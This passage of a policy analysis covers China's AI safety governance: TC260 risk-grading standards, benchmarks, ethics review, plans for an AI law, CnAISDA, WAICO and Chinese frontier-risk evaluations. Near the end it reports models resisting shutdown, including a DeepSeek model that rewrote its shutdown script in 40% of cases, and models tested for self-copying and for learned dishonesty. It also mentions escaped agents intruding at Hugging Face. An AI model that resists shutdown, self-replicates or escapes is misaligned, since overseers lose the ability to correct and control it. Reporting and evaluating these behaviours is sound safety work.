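The framework's scheme for grading risks is the clearest case of guidance turning into a standard. TC260 published a draft of the standard ten months after releasing version 2.0 of the framework. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) explains that a developer or operator first classifies an application by its sector, its level of intelligence and its task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously. The grade then depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and the strictest applicable result determines the overall grade.

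For example, a port might use one AI application both to answer truck drivers' questions and to steer cranes. A wrong answer would delay a truck, a low risk, but a crane error could kill several workers, which might count as major. The whole application would then be rated major, whereas averaging the two risks would understate the danger from the cranes.

This rule partly fixes a weakness in the framework, where a harmless use and a small scale could lower the grade of a very capable model. However, the draft covers applications, and an experimental model used only by its developer's researchers may not count as one. The draft also provides only a method for assigning grades, so other rules would have to set the consequences.

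The standard may not be final for some time. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments, 14 months after publication. China Briefing infers that TC260 expects a great deal of input from industry. But the year could be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after the draft appeared, a normal consultation period for a Chinese national standard.

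TC260 is also writing guidance for particular industries. In January 2026 it sought comments on a general guide to AI application security, whose drafters included people from two of the largest state banks and from the health, transport and broadcasting authorities. Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) describes a companion draft on ethics from April. In July the committee sought participants to write separate documents on finance, healthcare and broadcasting. These projects concern AI that banks and hospitals already use, so they continue the framework's focus on how AI is used rather than what a model can do.

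### Two benchmarks under one ministry

The MIIT-backed benchmark also concentrates on familiar problems. A research centre under the ministry is recruiting companies and experts to build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It will score generative models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will feed the models large numbers of unusual inputs while people check the results for leaked data, invented facts and "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

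The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the research centre has probably adopted that list, which leaves out frontier risks. The centre wants the benchmark to help companies with compliance, and using the standard's list would help them prepare for filing.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another institute under MIIT, went further in February 2026 with version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields to the risks it covers. According to AI Safety in China, the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks, and the first results were about agents that run on phones and other devices. CAICT publishes its results without naming the models, which limits the pressure on any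 one company.

### What became binding in 2026

Most of the binding AI rules that Chinese agencies issued in the spring of 2026 covered other subjects. On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies completed a regulation on AI companions, services that provide continuous emotional interaction. Since 15 July it has prohibited companies from offering virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. A draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation in a crisis, such as when a user talks of suicide. The final text requires companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

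Eight days earlier, MIIT and nine other institutions had issued measures on ethics review, which matter more for frontier AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they start. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. Unlike filing, ethics review takes place before the product is built and is not limited to services for the public. It could therefore cover a powerful model that a laboratory never intends to release.

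How much protection the ethics review offers depends on standards for assessing risks and training reviewers, which have not been issued yet. A company's own committee does the first review unless the company pays an outside centre to do it. Ethics committees are used to asking about privacy, consent and fairness, and may not know how to judge whether a planned model could help someone attack a power grid. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reports that by August MIIT was organizing trials of ethics review in several cities.

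### TC260's AI safety working group

Most of the technical standards will come from TC260's new AI Safety Working Group (WG9), which the committee announced on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group on emerging technology handled AI safety along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry, and a state centre for evaluating information security.

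Zhou's laboratory has published a framework for frontier risks, and at the group's first meeting Zhou called for anticipating such risks. Zhou also suggested that countries might recognize each other's test results. The six priorities that TC260 published four days later are more conventional. The table's assessments of these priorities are based mainly on their titles and related documents, because the standards are mostly unwritten.

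| Priority for 2026 | Main concern | Bearing on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying and grading applications | Harm in particular uses | Limited: intelligence is one of three dimensions |
| Assessing the maturity of security capabilities | How well organizations manage AI security | Little |
| Human-like interactive services | Emotional dependence, protection of minors | None |
| Agent safety | Permissions, tools, attacks on agents | Some: limits on autonomy and means of intervention |
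| Guardrails | Blocking harmful requests and answers | Depends on which harms the standard covers |
| Data security and personal information | Leaks and privacy | Little |

None of the six is a standard for testing whether a model can help make weapons, deceive its evaluators or resist shutdown. The agent and guardrail standards could include such tests if Zhou's priorities prevail. WG9's revision of the AI Safety Standards System, TC260's list of planned standards, will be a better indication of whether such tests are planned. The current version, from January 2025, is still based on version 1.0 of the framework.

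The newsletter AI Safety in China regards the new group as a sign that AI safety has become a higher priority. Its publisher, Concordia AI, has since joined WG9, so the newsletter has unusually good access but also some interest in presenting the group as important.

### A proposal to add frontier safety policies

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues first published in November 2025, argues that China could deal with catastrophic AI risks through its existing emergency system. Most of the six researchers work at Chinese universities, and their proposal is not government policy.

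China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of emergencies such as floods and epidemics into four phases, and TC260's guide applies the same phases to AI. Zhang and colleagues propose adding measures for frontier models to each phase.

| Phase | In TC260's guide | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Response teams, escalation procedures, drills | Capability thresholds, each with its own safeguards; shared information about threats |
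| Monitoring and early warning | Real-time monitoring of inputs and outputs | Regular dangerous-capability tests; watching data centres for AI that copies itself |
| Response and rescue | Suspension or retraining, reports to regulators | Cutting off access inside the company as well as for the public |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Audits and updated plans | Investigations that don't assign blame; exercises based on near misses |

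The filing system would require developers to submit a frontier safety policy with several thresholds above the model's current abilities, and to include tests for catastrophic risks in the safety assessment. Regulators could set the thresholds or leave them to developers, as California does.

For example, a developer might promise that any model past its threshold for biological weapons will refuse detailed biology questions from unverified users and that nobody will be able to download the model's weights. If a later version passes the threshold in a test, the safeguards apply at once, so nobody has to work out a response during a crisis.

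Such a policy suits a government that is undecided about catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky, an American researcher who has written on these "if-then commitments", to make the point that people can agree on what to do if a model becomes dangerous without agreeing on whether this will happen soon.

The proposal also has weaknesses, some of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Tests detect only dangers that someone has foreseen and knows how to measure. Companies that audit themselves may report too little, while officials may write rules that are too rigid. Most of the benefit would come in the first two phases, before an emergency starts. Companies can also change voluntary policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to make the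 requirements binding.

Their evidence that Chinese regulators are ready for this step is thinner. They cite the numerical pass marks in the filing standard as proof that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" standards, but those marks measure whether a model's answers are acceptable, not what it can do. They also cite TC260's 2024 warning about self-copying AI and biological weapons as a precedent, but the warning's removal from the 2025 standard could equally be evidence of reluctance.

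Filing is an awkward place to attach such a duty because it comes after training and applies only to public services. A frontier safety policy usually covers a whole company, so a developer that had to adopt one to file a chatbot might also have to apply it to its unreleased models. Laboratories with no public product would still not be covered.

### Plans for a national AI law

A national law could close that gap, and the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both mentioned one. In March 2026 the new five-year plan called for a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI", as The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports. The NDRC's work report that month asked for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

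The State Council's 2026 agenda again included comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). TMTPost reported that an NDRC spokesperson promised on 31 July to speed up the AI law.

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, gave the most detailed statement at a commission press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang said that China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, write further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and establish safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Beijing Daily's *国家发展改革委：加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法，明确合规边界* (2026) gives the fullest account.

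Wang said safety should apply to research and development as well as use. If the law followed this literally, it could cover training and internal use, which filing does not. But "life cycle" can be interpreted in different ways. The filing standard already covers stages from training data to monitoring after launch, yet it does not include tests for dangerous capabilities.

In the same statement, Wang promised to ease the burden on companies through transition periods, regulatory sandboxes, lower compliance costs and regular reviews to change rules that no longer fit. The government would "push" developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, which is weaker than a legal duty with a deadline.

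Wang also called for countries to warn each other about vulnerabilities and risks, as Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports, and said a Chinese model had recently helped in the response to an international incident. This was probably the intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze the intrusion.

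None of this is in force. Caixin pointed out the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI, and the government has not yet published a draft. The drafts in circulation come from legal scholars:

- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has revised its "Model Law" several times. In an outline of version 4.0, its scholars would require developers to monitor and assess foundation models and to prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. The same duties would extend to agents.
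- Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft in 2024. In 2026 they added a research agenda that calls for safety standards at the technical frontier, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.
- A Nanjing University group released a 13-page "Basic Law" in April 2026 that leaves most details to later regulations. It bans some uses and classifies others as high-risk, mainly by sector and by their effect on people's rights.
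- Zhejiang University scholars published a further draft in October.

The Academy's outline is the closest to the transition plans because it treats foundation models themselves as the source of extreme risk and puts the duty on their developers. Its scholars have influence, and some also work with the group at the China University of Political Science and Law, but the government is free to ignore them. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

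Local governments may settle some questions first. In October, *Liaowang*, a magazine published by Xinhua, described local AI legislation as exploratory work for later national rules on AI safety. Provinces and cities have often played this role in China, but they also compete for AI companies, so they have little reason to impose expensive tests on frontier models first.

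## The China AI Safety and Development Association

ControlAI and Amodei both want a public body to oversee the testing of dangerous models. Britain and the United States announced government institutes for this kind of work in 2023, and CnAISDA's founders call CnAISDA the Chinese equivalent. But it is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks with no known legal powers, and it has spent most of its time dealing with foreign experts rather than Chinese AI companies.

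### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite strong objections. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes there. The best account of what followed in China is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. It reports that the new institutes inspired a small group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek one of their own.

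It took the group 15 months. Meanwhile, other governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. A few Chinese experts attended some of the meetings, but China was not a member.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists several unconfirmed guesses that observers made in private about the reason. Chinese ministries may have been slow to agree on an unfamiliar kind of institution, or the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not receiving an invitation.

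Within China, the idea came up in public at a Beijing conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panelists welcomed the prospect of a national institute. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Some observers took this to mean that China would soon have an agency to test advanced models. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutes, and people launched websites claiming to represent the Chinese institute. In September the AI researcher Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but the government had still announced nothing.

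CnAISDA first appeared at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. More than 60 experts took part, according to the organizers' report, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2025). Xue Lan, who heads that institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the meeting. He said the new body was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent China in dealings with the other institutes.

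At the launch, CnAISDA presented a document with six proposals for international cooperation. The document proposes making the United Nations the central forum, with safety institutes sharing good practice and discussing common risks. It also calls for the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating, which is close to the goal of the transition plans.

The document's English and Chinese texts differ slightly. Both call for early warning about AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but only the English mentions "early warning thresholds." This matters because setting a threshold requires people to decide in advance what counts as too dangerous, while early warning alone lets them wait until a concern arises. Neither version proposes a figure or a test.

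### A network of eight institutions

The Chinese name, *Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo*, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name changes "network" to "association", drops "research" and puts safety before development. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to emphasize safety to foreigners and development at home. The founders may also have avoided "network" because the international group of institutes already used the word. The English name was not quite settled at the launch, and the organizers' report on the Paris event uses both word orders.

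"Network" is the more accurate description. CnAISDA has eight founding institutions, which all keep their own staff and work:

| Institution | Type | Relevance to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Contact point for the network; home of several leading figures |
| Peking University | University | Academic research |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Zeng Yi's work on AI safety and ethics |
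| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | Evaluations; dialogues with Western scientists |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research centre | Builds advanced models and evaluates them |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Helped to organize the Paris launch |
| CAICT | Think tank under MIIT | Runs a safety benchmark |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research body under MIIT | Little previous work on AI safety |

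CCID's inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues most. It coordinates more than 20 organizations, including China's semiconductor industry association, and does some work for the military industry. It may handle administration for CnAISDA, as it does for industry groups, or it may represent the development side. CCID's membership could make some foreign governments more cautious. BAAI is already a problem for American partners because in March 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts technology exports to it.

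The government chose a network, so it did not have to pick one institution among those that had some claim to the role. But outsiders cannot easily tell who in the network is responsible for what. At the launch, the website listed ten experts but no director.

The two city-level institutes are not on the list. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in September 2024 under Zeng and does some of a national institute's work for the municipality, apparently including safety evaluations of Chinese models. Zeng is also one of the leading figures on CnAISDA's website, so the institute has at least a personal link to the national network. A similarly named group started in Shanghai in July 2024, but little is publicly known about its work.

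### Tsinghua and the leading figures

Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, as are many of its experts. Tsinghua trains much of China's technical elite, advises the government and has long had close ties with foreign universities, so it was a natural host for a body that must deal with both officials and foreigners.

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and China's only Turing Award winner, gives CnAISDA scientific authority. He told the World AI Conference in 2024 that humans had found a way to create a much more powerful species and would be eliminated if they did nothing. He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about existential risk. BAAI is also closely involved in these meetings, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*,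 a survey the American think tank IAPS published before CnAISDA's launch.

Xue is an adviser to the State Council and signed two of the dialogues' first three statements. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, became CnAISDA's main public advocate, although the website did not list Fu in mid-2025. In a newspaper article about the launch, Fu urged the leading AI powers to set aside a protected space for work on catastrophic risks. Fu also defended open-source models in the article, arguing that they may be easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find problems. This defense is hard to reconcile with the launch document's aim of stopping the spread of dangerous models, since an open release cannot be undone.

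These experts worried about extreme risks well before CnAISDA existed, so there is little reason to think they adopted the subject to impress foreigners. The government's motives may differ. Singer and colleagues think Beijing supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, while its immediate priority remained economic growth.

CnAISDA's formal link to the state is unclear. Fu wrote that it was founded with government support, and the organizers of the Paris event said the same. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up article by Singer and colleagues in AI Frontiers, reports that an NDRC official later publicly confirmed this support. Some members are under ministries, and all are subject to state supervision. But the government has not published a decision giving CnAISDA legal status, a supervising ministry or powers over companies.

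### Whether it still mainly represents China abroad

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA served mainly to represent China in international discussions and did not seem built to test frontier models independently. It had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, had started with about £50 million ($68 million) a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The follow-up article found no change in CnAISDA's resources later that year.

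In July 2025, CnAISDA organized the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. At the session, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also reissued Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the original version but was missing from the new one, which suggests that CnAISDA has limited influence even over voluntary commitments.

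The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes an event CnAISDA held on 18 July 2026, where the subjects were more technical than a year earlier. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. They discussed how to evaluate frontier models, whether countries could recognize each other's safety standards, and what safety institutes should do.

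Yao listed three risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably people losing the ability to think for themselves. Yao also presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation. The other speakers covered national AI capability, safety benchmarks and a "maturity model" for safety. TC260's new working group also lists the maturity of companies' security among its priorities, so the network and the standards committee are partly working on the same things.

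The organizers now say that CnAISDA will represent China, advance research on evaluation and promote safety standards. That is a wider role than they described in Paris, but there is little evidence for it. The research at the July meeting came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which would probably have done it without CnAISDA. CnAISDA has no publicly known budget, permanent staff or test reports in its own name, and no publicly recorded joint tests with foreign institutes. Individual members have done more on their own. BAAI worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and Shanghai AI Laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's institute.

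The 2025 conclusion therefore still seems right about CnAISDA itself, but Paul Triolo argues that focusing on it is a mistake because it is only one part of a larger system. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of conference reports by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), he describes a division of labour in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the systems for testing models while researchers in Beijing work out which risks to test for. Zeng's group, for example, has produced a benchmark that covers catastrophic and existential risks. On this view, foreigners who waited for a single Chinese institute missed the work developing around CnAISDA.

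Triolo is probably right that China has much more expertise than CnAISDA's tiny apparatus suggests. But expertise spread over many institutions does not give China an evaluator, as Triolo partly concedes. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models and might have to judge its competitors' products. There is also little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, also from 2026, states more bluntly that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

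Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference as Triolo, was less impressed. People close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice "safety" still meant security and control of information, and company laboratories gave little attention to loss of control. Both accounts could be accurate if the safety specialists have moved ahead of the officials and companies that would have to act on their work. CnAISDA's members are mostly safety specialists, so a foreign visitor who meets only them could easily overestimate how much the rest of the system has changed.

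### How it compares with other institutes

Britain has renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Canada and France chose a structure closer to China's, with the work spread over existing institutions. The table compares all five countries. The entries for every country but China mostly describe its position in 2025.

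| | Legal status | Testing | Access to models before release | Research | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Tests models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks | By agreement with companies | Its own, including on safety cases | Founding member of the international network |
| United States: CAISI | Part of the Commerce Department | Tests models for similar abilities | By agreement; a 2026 presidential order added another voluntary process | Its own, with work on standards | First chair of the international network |
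| Canada | Coalition of existing institutions with a government mandate | Shared among the institutions | No known right to demand it | Through the institutions | Founding member |
| France | Coalition of existing institutions with a government mandate | Shared among the institutions | No known right to demand it | Through the institutions | Founding member |
| China: CnAISDA | Coalition with government support; exact status unclear | None of its own; some members test models | No known right to demand it | Through the institutions | Main activity; not a founding member |

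A safety case, in the first row, is a structured argument by a developer that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

CnAISDA's structure is therefore not unusual. It shows more interest in catastrophic risk than some newer institutes do, since France did not mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when it announced its own. Other institutes also lack legal powers, and even the British and American ones have relied on companies' consent to test models. In the United States, intelligence, energy and cybersecurity agencies work in the same field as the institute, and Asia Society found that none of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models.

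The biggest difference is that Britain and the United States have government employees who test models. If a British or American company has an agreement with its government's institute, specialists can test a model before its release and warn the company if, for example, it could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The government will then know about the danger, even if the specialists cannot stop the release.

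A Chinese company that wants to offer a model to the public must first give the local CAC office working test accounts. Officials there can delay the launch, but they mostly check for prohibited content and may never ask about viruses. Some CnAISDA members would know what to ask, but they have no known right to see the model before launch. If the company publishes the weights, these experts can download the model and test it thoroughly, but only once it is available to everyone.

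China already has compulsory access to models and a good deal of expertise, but in different institutions. Giving the CAC's reviewers a list of dangerous-capability tests and lending them a few specialists from Shanghai AI Laboratory might achieve more than giving CnAISDA a large budget, although the reviewers would still have no access to unreleased models.

CnAISDA falls well short of what the plans call for because it can't require companies to do anything. But it is closer in purpose to the plans than the filing and labeling rules are, because its launch document explicitly mentions catastrophic and existential risks. Its founders saw the British and American institutes and set out to create a counterpart, so the foreign influence is also unusually easy to trace.

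Any effect CnAISDA has on Chinese rules will probably come through its members' other positions. Zhou Bowen, one of its leaders, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. In 2025, Singer and colleagues predicted that CnAISDA would matter mainly by raising the standing of people and institutions that were already important. Such indirect influence will be hard to measure, because a future standard on dangerous capabilities could owe as much to Zhou's job in Shanghai as to CnAISDA.

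### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has since founded a second international body, this one with governments as members. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 but gave few details. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. It will be an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

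China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Venezuela, but no major Western democracy. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented the organization as a response to calls from the Global South. Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, although WAICO is outside the UN system.

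Observers disagree about what China wants from WAICO. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls it a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Schaefer will not believe it is gaining ground until a broader range of countries joins. A more generous interpretation is that WAICO will complement the UN, which held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva ten days before the signing. Governments that made submissions to that dialogue put help with skills and capacity first, and WAICO offers much the same. Graylin thinks China's intentions are competitive but WAICO's programme is compatible with the UN's, and so recommends that Western countries engage with WAICO.

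WAICO does little to provide the international agreement that the transition plans call for. The United States has not joined, and WAICO's stated aims include neither limits on training runs nor inspections of data centres.

Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that WAICO, then only a proposal with no members or programme, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The prediction has proved right about political attention. Xi gave the keynote speech, the foreign minister signed for China, and the head of the UN attended, while CnAISDA's contribution to the same week was a private evening meeting for about 70 people.

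But that meeting took place two days after the signing, and its organizers still described CnAISDA as China's representative in dealings with foreign safety institutes. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which helped host the meeting, also presents WAICO mainly as a way to give developing countries a stronger voice and more training. The people closest to CnAISDA evidently don't think WAICO has taken over their work.

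The two memberships also suit different tasks. Ethiopia can ask WAICO for help training engineers or finding affordable computing power. Britain isn't a WAICO member, so WAICO is of little use to its institute for comparing tests of AI models for biological weapons risks with Chinese researchers, but CnAISDA can put the institute in touch with the right laboratory. WAICO could still move into CnAISDA's field by writing international standards for evaluating models, especially if its members agreed to accept each other's results.

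Washington and Beijing don't depend on either body for their most sensitive discussions. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in September 2026, the two governments agreed to continue talks on AI safety and explored an alert system for serious incidents (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

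## Company risk frameworks and tests for dangerous capabilities

CnAISDA runs no tests of its own, but several of its members do. One of them, Shanghai AI Laboratory, helped write the closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a response to each. Leading Chinese developers have been slower to publish such policies. METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no company from China.

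### The industry alliance's commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. The alliance works closely with CAICT, the institute under MIIT, and helps recruit companies for CAICT's tests. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks.

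These promises are sensible, but they set no level of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. They are also voluntary, and DeepSeek faced no known consequences for being absent from the version that CnAISDA reissued in 2025.

Sixteen companies had made a more specific international commitment earlier, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16, and it still had not published a framework two years later.

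### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The laboratory used it to assess seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

The framework uses two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, while a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. Together they create three zones:

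| Zone | Test result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine release, with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, release or both |

Suppose tests show that a model crosses the yellow line because it can help an amateur fix a failed step in growing a virus. The developer might then offer the model only through its own servers, filter biology questions and check customers. If the next version could guide the same amateur through the whole process, it would cross the red line, and the developer would have to stop.

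These zones, like Google DeepMind's critical capability levels but unlike TC260's grades, depend only on what a model can do, so they would also cover unreleased models. But Chinese developers that publish their models' weights would struggle to meet the yellow zone's requirement for controlled release.

In the laboratory's first round of tests, in 2025, all the recent frontier models fell into the green and yellow zones, and none crossed a red line.

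### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of February 2026

The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max. It adds experiments in five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical weapons and collusion.

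For cyberattacks, one test measured whether a model could help a human attacker, and another measured whether it could attack alone. The first used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes.

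The second test was an expanded version of PACEbench, a set of simulated networks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness without help. The new version has 32 environments. None of the seven models tested in an earlier round got past real defences such as web application firewalls, according to AI Safety in China.

These limits did not last long. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser in the first half of 2026, and wrote working exploits without human guidance. The laboratory had stopped testing on 31 January. An early-warning threshold is useful only if somebody tests new models soon after they appear, or preferably before.

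The results on deception and agents may last longer because they concern how dangerous behavior starts:

- Training data in which only 1–5% of the examples were bad could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only slightly.
- Agents that built up their own memories and tools sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts. Written reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.
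- Newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than older ones. A training method that makes models harder to persuade reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models would copy themselves to other machines while under repeated threat of termination. This directly tests for one of the loss-of-control risks in TC260's framework.

Co-author Zhou Bowen knows such tests well and, as chair of TC260's working group on AI safety, is the person best placed to turn them into a national standard.

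### Concordia's monitoring

Concordia AI tests models more regularly, through a platform that gives each model a risk index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. A very capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests can therefore score lower than a weaker model that answers them.

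The platform's first report, from late 2025, covered models from 15 developers. According to the summary *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index of any model rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The index stayed low in all four areas for the GPT and Claude families. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, it spiked early and then fell.

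In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the trends had diverged, as safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in method may explain part of the increase, and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

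### DeepSeek pays for an outside evaluation

In November 2026, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to the report, the two sides agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model through an API, with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

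| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but cannot complete an attack on a live target alone |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but is behind the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Its attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion less often than other models |
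| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but sometimes resists shutdown |

DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas, and Concordia found it much safer than its predecessor. But without guardrails, in 40% of the relevant cases, the model rewrote the script that would have shut it down. With guardrails, the figure fell to 12%.

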